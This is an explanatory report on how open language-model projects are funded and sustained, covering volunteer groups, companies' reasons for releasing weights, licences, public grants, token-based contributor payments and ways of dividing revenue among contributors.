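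The SpeakLeash foundation develops the Bielik models for Polish. Its supercomputing partner, Cyfronet, approached it first, much as Jean Zay had approached Hugging Face. Cyfronet was building a new machine, Helios, and needed to run demanding tests on it anyway, so it offered to use some of that time to train a Polish model. SpeakLeash started from the weights of Mistral 7B. Its founders make the critical decisions about training, while other members collect text, build applications and write tests, including one for emotional intelligence in Polish.

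Researchers at Masakhane, the network for African languages, have used several smaller sources of computing power, including credits from Google and OpenAI and a Canadian scheme that pools machines for universities. Masakhane's representative called the Canadian machines "good enough" for academic work but not for training something like Llama. Members helped to adapt Llama to 20 African languages, and the result, Lugha-Llama, scored higher than the original on a multilingual version of MMLU. Masakhane's datasets and the researchers it has trained may matter more than the model, because both remain useful when a better model is released.

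Linåker and colleagues interviewed these groups while they were active, and groups that had quietly collapsed would have been harder to find. Three surviving groups therefore can't prove that a narrow aim keeps volunteers. Masakhane had to hire its community manager because volunteers kept leaving, so modest projects lose people too.

### Salaries, scale or a planned ending?

| Group | Who supplied the computing power | Who gained most visibly | What survives |
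|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Google and CoreWeave at first | Members who found AI jobs; companies that used its data and models | A small research institute, its tools and models |
| BigScience | The French state | Hugging Face; contributors hired by Mistral and Cohere | BLOOM, its data and training log, and BigCode |
| LAION | Volunteers and donors; Stability AI for Stable Diffusion | Stability AI; later, the founders of Black Forest Labs | A cleaned dataset |
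| Aya | Google and Cohere | Speakers of neglected languages; Cohere | Models, data and a site for collecting more |
| SpeakLeash | Cyfronet, after Mistral's pre-training | Polish users and developers | Bielik, Polish data and tests |
| Masakhane | Universities and company credits, after Meta's pre-training | African researchers and students | Datasets, adapted models and a network with a paid manager |

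EleutherAI's crisis in 2022 had more to do with salaries than with the price of chips. It had just trained its largest model on CoreWeave's GPUs, and many of the members who left went to organisations that could pay them. Activity picked up later that year, when Biderman helped contributors find funding to work on EleutherAI part-time. She also started new projects in public around the same time, so the funding may not fully explain the increase.

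The cost of training large models better explains why the institute didn't go back to competing to build them afterwards. DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million to train the model behind its chatbot, which the Chronicle described as cheap for the industry. That is still twice EleutherAI's annual budget. But Biderman might not have resumed competing even with more money, since she no longer thought the world needed EleutherAI to supply large models.

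BigScience ended mainly because its organisers had planned it as a workshop with a finite task. It had already finished BLOOM when Mistral hired some of its best-known contributors, so those hires didn't cause its thousand volunteers to leave. Continuing at that scale would have required another large grant of public computing time, and Hugging Face would have had to assign a good part of its staff to the project again.

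The researchers behind Stable Diffusion needed a sponsor to pay for the chips to train a large model, and providing $600,000 of computing gave that sponsor, Stability, a strong claim to the model. Investors' money then turned a disagreement about credit into one about a company worth $1 billion. That money did not stop the volunteers' part of the work, since LAION withdrew its dataset because of its contents rather than Stability's wealth.

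The language groups avoided the cost of pre-training by starting from models that companies had already trained. At $2 an hour, pre-training the 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would cost about $750,000, while SpeakLeash got Mistral 7B for free. Its volunteers could spend their time on Polish, where a few thousand people who know the language can still add something that a much richer company has overlooked. If Mistral and Meta had kept their weights private, both Bielik and Lugha-Llama would have needed a different starting point.

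## Why do companies give models away, and how far can a community depend on them?

Mistral and Meta had no obligation to release the models that SpeakLeash and Masakhane built on, and neither company has to release another. Whether volunteers can keep building on companies' models depends on what the companies gain by releasing them.

### What a free model earns

When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, its head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, wrote that "Openness isn't altruism". A company that releases a model gives up some of the money it could have made by selling access and may help its competitors, so it needs to gain something in return.

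Companies gain most directly by selling something that people use with the model. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so a business that starts with a free Qwen model may later rent Alibaba's machines to run it. Nvidia sells chips and gives away its Nemotron models. This can be profitable even if only a few users become paying customers. Suppose a cloud company releases a model and loses $30 million a year that it would have made selling access to it. If 100,000 businesses try the model, and 1% become cloud customers who each bring in $50,000 a year in profit, the company makes $50 million a year, more than it lost.

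A free model can also hurt rivals. Meta earns its money from advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so a good free model threatens their revenue more than Meta's. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) describes fears that open models will turn AI into a commodity, with disastrous effects on the leading laboratories' profit margins.

Outsiders may also improve the model. Mark Zuckerberg said that the more people used Llama, "the more the flywheel will spin" for making it better. If a company spends $2 billion a year running models in its own products, an outsider's improvement that cuts the cost by 5% saves it $100 million. The same improvement would save a start-up that spends $20 million only $1 million. A well-known release also helps a company recruit, because researchers like others to see their work.

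Companies have explained their motives in more detail for software than for models. Osborne's *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* covers 43 AI programs that companies and other organisations donated to the Linux Foundation between 2018 and 2022. Maintainers of 16 projects answered a questionnaire. All of them said attracting new contributors was important, 88% wanted more people to use the software, and 63% wanted to influence industry standards. One maintainer said the company would have done the same work anyway, but expected to benefit from "a community helping us achieve our own goals".

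Osborne's interviewees said that using outside help meant rejecting poor contributions and spending time and money on training outsiders. Some also suspected that Meta had given up control of PyTorch to eliminate Google's TensorFlow as a competitor, but nobody from PyTorch answered the questionnaire. Osborne worked for the Linux Foundation as a research contractor, and a company that wanted to get rid of a project would probably not have said so.

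Osborne noted in 2024 that companies were handing software to neutral foundations, but not their models. Meta, for example, handed PyTorch to a foundation whose board includes its rivals, but Llama's users still depended on Meta alone.

### Why a company with a small lead might release

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) gives a mathematical theory of when releasing a model is profitable. "GPT" here also stands for "general-purpose technology". In the theory, one company has a model that is better than the best free one, and many applications could use either. The company owns some of these applications, and outsiders own the rest.

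In each period, the company either releases its model permanently or keeps it closed and sets a price. Outsiders then decide whether to pay for it or use the free one. If the company releases its model, everyone who uses it helps to improve it:

*next quality = current quality + a × company's computing + b × outsiders' computing*

If the company keeps it closed, the last term disappears, and outsiders who don't want to pay improve the free rival instead.

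Habibi finds that the company should release its model if its lead is small, because outsiders would pay little for a slight improvement. Once the lead is large enough, the company earns more by selling access. It should still charge less than the price that would earn the most in the short term, because a high price drives outsiders to the free model and makes that model better.

A company's decision also depends on its size, meaning the share of applications it owns. Mid-sized companies are the most likely to release a model. A company that owns 1% of the applications gains little from a better model and could sell access to the other 99%, while one that owns 95% has few outsiders to help it. Habibi argues that even the largest technology companies own only a modest share of everything that language models could be used for, so Meta would count as mid-sized.

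As free models get better, the theory also predicts that only companies with many applications will find it worthwhile to develop new ones. Volunteers would then depend on fewer suppliers.

Habibi compared the theory with data on 86 models. For every 10 points a model scored above the best open model on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release it. Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to release a model than other companies. Both patterns fit the theory, but they are only correlations.

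Habibi also tested whether a release leads outsiders to do more work. After Meta released the first LLaMA to researchers in February 2023, about 6,400 language-model researchers increased their weekly GitHub activity by an average of 120%, relative to 4,800 programmers who had worked on projects unrelated to AI. That average gives a lot of weight to people who had done very little before, because going from one contribution a month to ten is a 900% increase. In absolute terms, the rise was about 0.8 contributions per person a week. ChatGPT had come out three months earlier, which gave these researchers another reason to do more work.

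The theory's main weakness is its assumption that outsiders improve the released model directly, as they would improve Apache. In practice, most fine-tuned models stay separate from the original. The theory also assumes that release is permanent, but a company can release one version and keep the next closed.

### Estimating the value of future models

In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) assume instead that outsiders help improve only the owner's next model. In their account, each owner decides how open to make a model, and developers then choose which model to build on. The more developers choose a model, the better its owner's next one will be.

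The researchers scored each model's openness from 0 to 1 by averaging marks for its weights, licence, training data, design, fine-tuning and ease of running. For example, Qwen3-8B scored 0.92 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.42. They then combined these scores with monthly Hugging Face counts of how many developers had built on each model. The data cover 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025.

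Having 100 more developers was associated with a gain of about 0.05 in the next model's quality, on a scale where the best model in the data scored 0.58. At that rate, the average model's roughly 24 developers would correspond to a gain of 0.012. Even that may overstate the developers' effect, because a company whose models are improving quickly for other reasons will also attract more developers.

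Greater openness attracted developers to weaker models, but above a quality score of about 0.43 it was associated with fewer developers. Jamison and Yu suggest that the best models benefit less from openness because they are too large for many people to run themselves.

For an owner who has chosen the most profitable level of openness, the costs and benefits of going slightly further should balance:

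*immediate cost = immediate benefit from extra developers + later benefit from a better next model*

Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefit covers less than half of the cost, so the owners must expect most of their return later. Nobody can observe the cost directly, so Jamison and Yu first assumed that each developer was immediately worth 2.5 units to the owner, and worked out what cost would explain the owners' choices if the owners ignored the future. They then kept that cost, allowed for future benefits, and re-estimated each developer's immediate value. It fell to 0.03 units, and future benefits made up the difference.

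The estimated cost fell almost to zero when the starting value was 1 unit instead of 2.5, and doubled when it was 5. Future benefits remained the larger part in both cases, but this may reflect the method as much as what companies were thinking. All 95 models had public weights, so the study can't explain why some companies release nothing.

The estimates for individual companies are easier to believe. Alibaba was the only one with a clear immediate benefit, which makes sense for a company that sells cloud services. For Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, the immediate benefit could have been zero.

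If Jamison and Yu are right, the company earns its return when volunteers' work improves its next model. This is a problem for volunteers because nothing obliges the company to release that model.

### What Meta's licence controlled

A company can also keep some control over the models it has released. A fine-tuned model is an altered copy of the original, so whoever makes one has to follow the original's licence and pass on its conditions. The Apache licence requires little more than keeping the notices, but Meta wrote its own licence for Llama.

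Llama 2's licence barred people from using the model or its answers to improve any language model outside the Llama family. A volunteer who had used Llama 2 to write practice questions in Polish could not train a Mistral model on them. Meta dropped this ban with Llama 3.1 in 2024. The new licence instead required anyone who shared a model improved using Llama to put "Llama" at the start of that model's name.

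Companies with more than 700 million monthly users also needed a separate licence for Llama 2, which Meta could refuse. Few companies are that large, and several of them compete with Meta. The clause let Meta get help from thousands of outsiders without giving its biggest rivals the same model. It also covered derived models, so a volunteer could not let one of those rivals use her Polish version. Publishing only an adapter would not have helped, because anyone using it would still have needed Llama.

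Stefano Maffulli, then head of the Open Source Initiative, objected to Meta calling Llama 2 open source. He said Meta was confusing the term with "resources available to some users under some conditions".

### Three companies change course

Meta released the weights of its Llama models from 2023 to 2025 but kept those of its first Muse Spark models private. In August 2026 it began releasing weights again with Muse Glimmer, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). At the time, Zuckerberg called for lower US barriers to open models so that they could compete better with Chinese ones, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

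A much larger model followed in October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a new licence with "limited commercial terms" that lets many developers, though evidently not all, use the model for free.

Meta's return fits Habibi's theory. By August, Chinese companies had released strong models such as Kimi K3, so Meta had less to gain by keeping a similar model closed. Zuckerberg's wish to compete with Chinese models may be the same reason in different words.

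Alibaba, by contrast, moved from an open top model to a closed one. In August 2026 it released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first of its top "Max" models to be open, according to a post on a Korean PyTorch forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Three months later it launched Qwen4-Max but kept the weights private (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026).

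That decision is harder to explain with the theory, because Qwen4-Max has no clear lead over the best open model. It came first on only 4 of the 16 tests Alibaba published. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, it scored 48.5, compared with 67.2 for the open Kimi K3.1. Alibaba may want to stop other cloud companies from selling its best model.

Moonshot, the Chinese start-up that makes Kimi, doesn't fit Habibi's theory either. It has few applications of its own, so the theory suggests it should sell access and keep its models closed. Moonshot did offer Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own services in October, but it published the weights about two weeks later. It may need the publicity more than Alibaba, which has a huge cloud business.

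Moonshot also got help from Huawei, which announced that the model would run on its chips through vLLM and SGLang, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company cut hacking data before publishing the weights. After publication, Moonshot could no longer change other people's copies.

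| Model | Launched in 2026 | Weights | Memory needed at 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | August | Public | 15 gigabytes |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August | Public | 1,200 gigabytes |
| Muse Spark Open | October | Public | 408 gigabytes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October | Public since November | 1,400 gigabytes |
| Qwen4-Max | November | Private | 1,200 gigabytes |

Alibaba's decision matters less to hobbyists than to universities and hosting companies, because Qwen4-Max needs too much memory for almost anyone to run at home, let alone fine-tune. Alibaba plans to release small and medium-sized Qwen4 models, according to TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*. These would be far more useful to a volunteer with one graphics card.

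The best open-weight models are now a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to match earlier closed ones, and found that on 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The gap depends on the task, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found a longer one in computer security, where the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

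### Nobody can take the weights back

A company can't recall weights it has already released, which is valuable protection against the company changing course. If Alibaba never releases another model, anyone with a copy of Qwen3.8-Max can still run it. A model that reads old Norwegian church records today will read them just as well in 2036.

For many other jobs, though, an old model will fall further and further behind new ones. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones, and that the length of task closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months. Closed models could therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open ones could. If companies had stopped releasing weights then and the trend had continued, the gap would have grown to 16.4 months after a year, and closed models would have handled tasks about eight times as long.

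Volunteers can teach an old model some new things by fine-tuning it. But if they train it heavily on new text alone, it tends to get worse at what it could do before. Developers usually reduce this problem by mixing in some of the original training text, which outsiders mostly don't have. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Ai2, EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Marin as groups that release data and code as well as weights. Nvidia releases much, but not all, of the data for its Nemotron models.

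Even with the data, retraining a large model would be unaffordable. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its weights for each token. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which is only a guess, the earlier formula gives about 1.9×10²⁵ operations. That would cost roughly $80 million at the A100 prices used before.

If one company stops releasing models, volunteers can use their data and tests with another company's models. This works as long as some companies keep releasing good models, but one company's decision to release probably affects the others'. In Habibi's data, companies were less likely to release a model the further it was ahead of the best open one. If Moonshot didn't release its next model, the best open model would improve more slowly. Other companies' models would then be further ahead of it, which would give those companies more reason not to release them.

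## How could contributors be paid, or shared work be funded, without losing the community?

Volunteers who don't want to wait for the next free model from Alibaba or Meta need someone else to pay for engineers and computing. Companies, governments, foundations and buyers of digital tokens already pay for some of this work. Projects could also charge commercial users or give past contributors shares.

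| Arrangement | Who pays | Who decides | What earns the money | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored maintainers | Companies that use the software | Maintainers, if their rules protect them | Continuing work on the project | Sponsors leave, or one employer dominates |
| Public grants | Taxpayers | Officials and universities | Work that fits the policy | Money arrives late or the policy changes |
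| Philanthropy | Foundations and rich donors | The lab and its donors | Research the donors value | Donors lose interest, or staff leave for higher pay |
| Tokens | People who buy the tokens | Whoever writes the scoring rules | Computing that passes a test | The price falls, or people cheat the test |
| Paid licences | Larger commercial users | The owner of the rights | Owning the rights | Users switch to something free |
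| Shares for past work | A company's owners | The founders | Work already done | People dispute the split, or the company fails |

### One library with many funders

The maintainers of scikit-learn, a Python library, have tried several of these arrangements. Data scientists use the library to make predictions from tables of data, for example about which customers are likely to cancel a subscription. It usually runs on an ordinary computer, so the project mainly needs money for people's time. A student started it in 2007, and researchers at Inria, France's national institute for computer science, relaunched it in 2010.

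Osborne interviewed 25 of scikit-learn's maintainers and funders between November 2021 and April 2023. By then, Inria had put about €1.5 million into the library, including salaries, offices and computing. Companies paid €30,000 to €100,000 a year to join a consortium, and Nvidia also paid a full-time maintainer to help the library run on its chips. Small donations covered events and an internship. Even so, Julien Jerphanion, a maintainer, said volunteers did most of the work in their free time.

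Sponsors can suggest priorities through a technical committee, but the committee can't overrule a two-thirds majority of the maintainers. The maintainers once refused a documentation change that they thought would give a sponsor free advertising. Refusing is easier with several sponsors. If ten companies each pay €50,000, offending one of them risks a tenth of the budget, but if one company pays the whole €500,000, the maintainers' jobs may depend on keeping it happy.

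In November 2021 the French government announced a €32 million grant to expand scikit-learn and develop related tools, more than 20 times what Inria had spent. Officials at first wanted the maintainers to build a French alternative to PyTorch and TensorFlow, but gave way when the maintainers insisted on keeping to what they knew. Another condition was that the new tools not compete with French companies. This was harder to meet, because a free tool nearly always competes with somebody's paid one. Seventeen months after the announcement, the money still hadn't arrived.

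François Goupil, the community manager, welcomed a requirement to find matching money from other European sources. He told Osborne that it "would be dangerous" to depend entirely on companies or on the French government, partly because many good contributors aren't French. Osborne spoke to only three sponsors, and Goupil helped recruit them and reviewed the findings, so this account mostly reflects the maintainers' view.

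After those interviews, more of the funding began to go through one company. Inria spun off Probabl in 2023, and all of Inria's core maintainers became co-founders, according to scikit-learn's *Institutional support*. Probabl now employs 11 contributors and manages the whole sponsorship programme, according to scikit-learn's website. Some support remains separate. For example, Nvidia still employs a maintainer, and two charities, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and the Wellcome Trust, support four other people's work.

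Probabl had raised €18.5 million by October 2025, according to Sifted's *Open-source startup powering Spotify and JP Morgan's AI raises €13m seed* (2025). At an assumed €100,000 a year for each of its roughly 35 employees, the money would pay them for about five years, so Probabl has to find customers or more investors. It sells Skore, which helps companies manage their machine-learning models. In *Stepping up as probabl's CSO to supercharge scikit-learn and its ecosystem* (2026), Gaël Varoquaux, a founder of both the scikit-learn library and Probabl, argues that business customers will bring in resources to sustain the library.

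Yann Lechelle, Probabl's chief executive at the time of the funding, promised not to change scikit-learn's licence. The French state and Inria are also shareholders. Lechelle said this was meant to keep the library open source, but it put off some private investors. The two-thirds rule protects the maintainers from sponsors, but protects them less from a company that employs many of them. If Probabl ran short of money, scikit-learn could lose salaries and the organiser of its sponsorship at the same time.

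### Public computing and private gifts

Sponsorship on that scale can support a library but can't pay for pre-training. The Swiss national model, Apertus, took about 6 million GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost $12 million, more than a hundred times the price of scikit-learn's most expensive membership. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, develop Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. The research programme behind it began in December 2023 with more than 10 million GPU-hours and also has 20 million Swiss francs from the group of federal institutions that includes both universities, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*.

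The team released version 1.5 of Apertus in July 2026. According to the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026), Imanol Schlag, one of the team's leaders, said the aim was to provide trustworthy AI that organisations can build on, not to compete with the best private models. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that by September people had downloaded the model more than 4 million times and made over a hundred derived versions.

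Apertus is still well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses it, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Catching up would take more computing time, which other scientists also want. In its most recent completed round, the Swiss programme gave research projects 8.5 million GPU-hours, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*. Another training run the size of Apertus's would use about 70% of that.

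Somebody also has to pay to run the finished model. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) describes a free online service for Apertus with more than 115,000 GPU-hours set aside. Those hours are worth about $230,000 at the same price.

In the United States, Ai2 develops the fully open Olmo models. According to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), the National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded it $152 million over five years, including $77 million from Nvidia, and the first new computers came into service in May 2026. The award averages about $30 million a year, at least ten times EleutherAI's annual budget.

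Ai2 lost much of its Olmo team anyway. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, stepped down in March 2026, and the board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit." At least ten former staff, including the core of the Olmo team, joined Microsoft. Ai2's main funder, a $3.1 billion foundation created on the instructions of Ai2's late founder, Paul Allen, had also stopped providing an overall annual budget and begun judging proposals individually. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire that this change contributed to the departures.

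Funding by proposal suits work with a definite goal. In November 2026 Google gave Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn a weather model into an open tool for projecting climate change (Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). Such a proposal is harder to write for a general model, because so much of the effort goes into finding out what doesn't work. Ai2 estimates that exploration takes 82% of the effort in some cases. At that share, a $1 million final training run would come with another $4.6 million of experiments.

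Ai2 still releases open models and software. Its *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, published on 1 December, presents the latest, a small model for research tasks. But Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo and left in 2026, wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that fully open methods for the later stages of training were about as far behind as they had ever been. He blamed a system in which scientists struggle to get support for work meant for the public good, rather than the colleagues who joined companies.

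Marin has relied on donated computing. Google's free research programme supplied the chips for an early model, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), and the Huang foundation supplied those for the 535-billion-parameter run. The foundation's gift was worth about $12 million at the A100 prices used earlier. The run finished pre-training on 5 November 2026 (Dial, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, 2026), nearly four weeks before the date Open Athena had announced.

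According to Feuer's *Post-Training in the Open* (2026), Snowball, a smaller Marin model, was nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of its size in October. Feuer notes that little good public data exists for the later stages of training and that other new laboratories buy private datasets. Marin's developers can't easily do the same because they want anyone to be able to reproduce their models. More donated chips wouldn't solve that problem, but volunteers, including speakers of neglected languages, could help by writing data that everyone may use.

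### Can a non-profit bind itself?

People who give money or work to a non-profit laboratory take the risk that it will later become a business. OpenAI, for example, began as a non-profit in 2015 and received about $137 million in donations in its first four years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Its mission also saved it money on salaries, as nine of the first ten researchers it approached accepted far less than Google or Microsoft would have paid them.

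In 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's board to raise money from investors. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. In October 2025 the company dropped the cap and became a public benefit corporation, which has to consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit kept the right to appoint the company's directors and received about 26% of its shares.

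OpenAI was then valued at $500 billion, which made those shares worth about $130 billion, nearly a thousand times the early donations. This was an extremely good result for donors who wanted to build up a rich charity, but not for those who wanted OpenAI to publish its research, because by then it had kept its main models private for years.

Economists call this a commitment problem. Suppose a foundation gives a laboratory $10 million in return for a promise to publish everything, which the founders may sincerely intend to keep. Two years later the laboratory has a model that would be worth $1 billion if it stayed private. The foundation can threaten to withhold the next $10 million, but that is little compared with $1 billion. Volunteers have even less leverage, since they have already done the work.

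Charity law only partly protects shared work. An American charity can't give its assets to private owners, but it can sell them at a fair price or exchange them for shares. State attorneys general enforce the rules, and donors and volunteers usually can't sue. Much also depends on how the founders worded the charity's purpose. A board could defend a closed model much more easily under a duty to "benefit humanity" than under a duty to publish weights, code and data.

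A funder could also pay in instalments, releasing each one only after the laboratory has published its latest results. If the laboratory then changes course, the funder loses one instalment and the public keeps everything already published. Marin publishes as it goes, which has a similar effect. The Apache licence is irrevocable, so nobody can withdraw permission to use work already released under it.

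The founders of a company like Probabl could give an independent foundation a special share with the power to veto a sale or a change of licence. An ordinary minority shareholder can usually object to such decisions but not block them. A veto lasts longer than a chief executive's promise, but it also makes investors less willing to pay, as Lechelle found with state shareholders.

I would expect instalments and early publication to work best for models, because they don't rely on anyone going to court.

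None of these devices can stop people from leaving. Ai2 stayed a non-profit, but the core of its Olmo team still went to Microsoft. Companies can also choose to publish, as OpenAI did when it released the weights of its GPT-OSS models in 2025. Feuer cites those models as the standard Snowball has reached.

### Paying for updates with tokens

Some projects try to give contributors a direct share in the returns. They pay in tokens, which are tradable units recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep in agreement. Bittensor is a network of such projects, and the 72-billion-parameter Covenant run was one of them. It paid for useful updates roughly as follows:

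1. A participant trains a copy of the model on text assigned to her and uploads a compressed record of how the weights changed.
2. Another computer, called a validator, measures the model's error on some sample text before and after adding her update. The more the error falls, the better her score.
3. The validator compares the improvement on her assigned text with the improvement on other text. If she did the training herself, the model should improve more on her own text. If she copied someone else's update, it probably won't.
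4. The participants add the best updates to the shared model, and the network issues new tokens according to the scores.

The validator only has to test the result, not repeat the training, which would double the cost. But this gives participants a reason to produce whatever the test measures. If the sample text is mostly English, an update that improves the model's Polish may earn very little.

Prime Intellect, an American start-up, tested a different method in 2025 with its model INTELLECT-2. Outside machines used the model to write answers to mathematics and programming problems, and the developers trained it further on the results. Because a participant could cheat by running a smaller, cheaper model, each machine had to send a short fingerprint of the model's internal calculations along with its answers. A checker ran each finished answer through the correct model and compared the fingerprints.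 Checking is much faster than writing the answer, because the checker can process all the words at once instead of producing them one by one.

Schemes like this can also require a deposit, which a cheat loses. Suppose a batch of answers earns $10 and costs $8 to produce honestly or $2 to fake, and the checker tests one batch in ten:

*profit from honest work = $10 − $8 = $2*

*expected profit from cheating = 0.9 × $10 − $2 − 0.1 × deposit*

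With no deposit, cheating earns $7 a batch on average. It becomes less profitable than honest work once the deposit exceeds $50. A larger deposit would let the project check fewer batches, but it would also keep out people who can't afford to lock up the money.

INTELLECT-2's contributors used a test version of the ledger, so the run provides little evidence of how people respond to valuable tokens. Prime Intellect trained its next large model, INTELLECT-3, on 512 GPUs in a conventional cluster.

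### What the token price does

Someone who joined a run like Covenant with eight rented GPUs, at an assumed $4 an hour each, would pay $768 a day. If she earned three tokens a day, her income would depend on the price:

| Token price | Income a day | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $600 | Loses $168 |
| $300 | $900 | Makes $132 |
| $600 | $1,800 | Makes $1,032 |

At $200 she leaves, even if the model is improving and needs her chips. An owner who has already paid for the chips might stay, because electricity costs far less than renting chips. At $600 other people join. If the network issues the same number of tokens each day and the number of participants doubles, each gets half as many and earns $900 again. The project gets more computing when the token price is high, whether or not it can use the extra.

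A speculator who buys 100 tokens at $200 and sells them at $600 makes $40,000 without training anything. A participant who sold her tokens every day to pay the rent gets little of that gain. Bittensor also rewards people for holding tokens. Under rules it adopted in 2025, the people who do the work in a project get 41% of the tokens issued there. Validators and those who back them with their own tokens get another 41%, and the project's owner gets 18%.

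A token's price or number of holders is therefore a poor measure of participation. Covenant had about 17 participants at a time, regardless of how many people were trading the tokens.

Speculators are useful because participants can't pay their bills until somebody buys their tokens. In the long run, though, the tokens need a source of income other than new buyers. Selling access to the model is difficult if anyone can download it. One possible answer, from Pluralis, is to divide a model among many machines so that nobody ever holds all the weights. Users would have to pay the network, which could pay the people who trained the model. But the model would no longer be open-weight, so another volunteer couldn't download it and train it further in, for example, Polish.

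### Licences that ask for something back

A licence can require users to share their improvements instead of paying. The GNU General Public License requires this of people who distribute a modified program. It doesn't cover a company that runs the modified program on its own servers as an online service, because the company isn't distributing it. A stricter version, the Affero GPL, requires the company to offer its modified code to anyone who uses the program over a network.

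Licensing an inference engine under the Affero GPL would make it harder for a company to keep a faster version to itself, but the engine would also attract fewer companies. Google, for example, bans internal use of software under this licence. vLLM gets much of its code and testing hardware from companies, so it might have lost more than it gained under a stricter licence.

If thousands of people keep the rights to their own contributions, as they do in Linux, nobody can change the licence without asking them, which is good protection against a repeat of OpenAI. Some companies instead ask contributors to sign agreements that let the company relicense their work. The company can then offer the program for free under the strict licence and sell exceptions to customers who don't want to share their code. This gives the company a steady income, but it also gives the company a right to relicense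 everyone's work that no contributor has.

Sharing changes back is less useful for models than for software. A fine-tuned model may have the right licence and still be impossible to merge into the original. It is also unclear in many countries whether copyright covers model weights, so a licence may bind only the people who agreed to it.

Data licences can also protect a community. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence meant to keep the recordings with the communities that gave them. Outsiders can use the recordings less freely than openly licensed data. People who worry that a foreign company will sell their language back to them may find that restriction worthwhile.

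Under other licences, only larger businesses pay. Stability AI, for example, charges businesses to use its main models only if they have at least $1 million in annual revenue. A volunteer project could do the same, although its licence would no longer meet the definition of open source. If 20 large companies each paid $50,000 a year, the project would have $1 million a year and would have to decide who gets it.

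### Dividing $1 million

An inference engine might have four contributors. One adds support for a new chip, which takes 8,000 lines of code. Another fixes 80 small bugs. A third rewrites the memory manager in 200 lines. The fourth writes a little code but spends most of her time reviewing the others' work.

To divide the money by effect, the project estimates how much each contribution saves users. The bug fixes save $1.5 million a year and the reviewer's own code saves $500,000. Of the other two contributions, the chip support alone would save $1 million and the memory work alone $4 million, but together they save $8 million because the new chip benefits most from better use of memory.

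Credit for the extra $3 million depends on which contribution comes first. If the chip support comes first, it adds $1 million and the memory work adds $7 million. If the memory work comes first, each adds $4 million. A common solution, the Shapley value, averages each contribution's added value over every possible order. This gives the chip support credit for $2.5 million and the memory work credit for $5.5 million.

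| Contributor | Lines | Accepted changes | Paid by lines | Paid by changes | Paid by estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip support | 8,000 | 10 | $800,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Bug fixes | 1,000 | 80 | $100,000 | $800,000 | $150,000 |
| Memory work | 200 | 2 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $550,000 |
| Reviewing | 800 | 8 | $80,000 | $80,000 | $50,000 |

The same person can earn $20,000 or $550,000 for the same work, depending on the payment rule. Once people know the rule, they will also work differently. If contributors are paid by the line, nobody has a reason to replace 500 clumsy lines with 50 good ones. If they are paid by the change, the memory specialist could split her two changes into 100 small ones and raise her pay from $20,000 to about $505,000. The reviewer would have to read them all, and with AI agents this kind of padding would take almost no effort.

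Paying contributors for the effect of their work is fairer, but the payments are much harder to calculate. With four contributors there are 16 possible combinations of their work to test, and with 20 there are more than a million. The payments also depend on which chips and tasks the project tests, so contributors would argue about the tests instead of the code.

Each test of what data adds to a model could require another training run. Marin's developers ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to decide how much of each kind of text to use (Held, 2026, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*). They had started with 18.7 billion documents and sorted what they kept into 200 groups. From the experiments, they could learn that a group was useful, but not what they owed the author of any one document.

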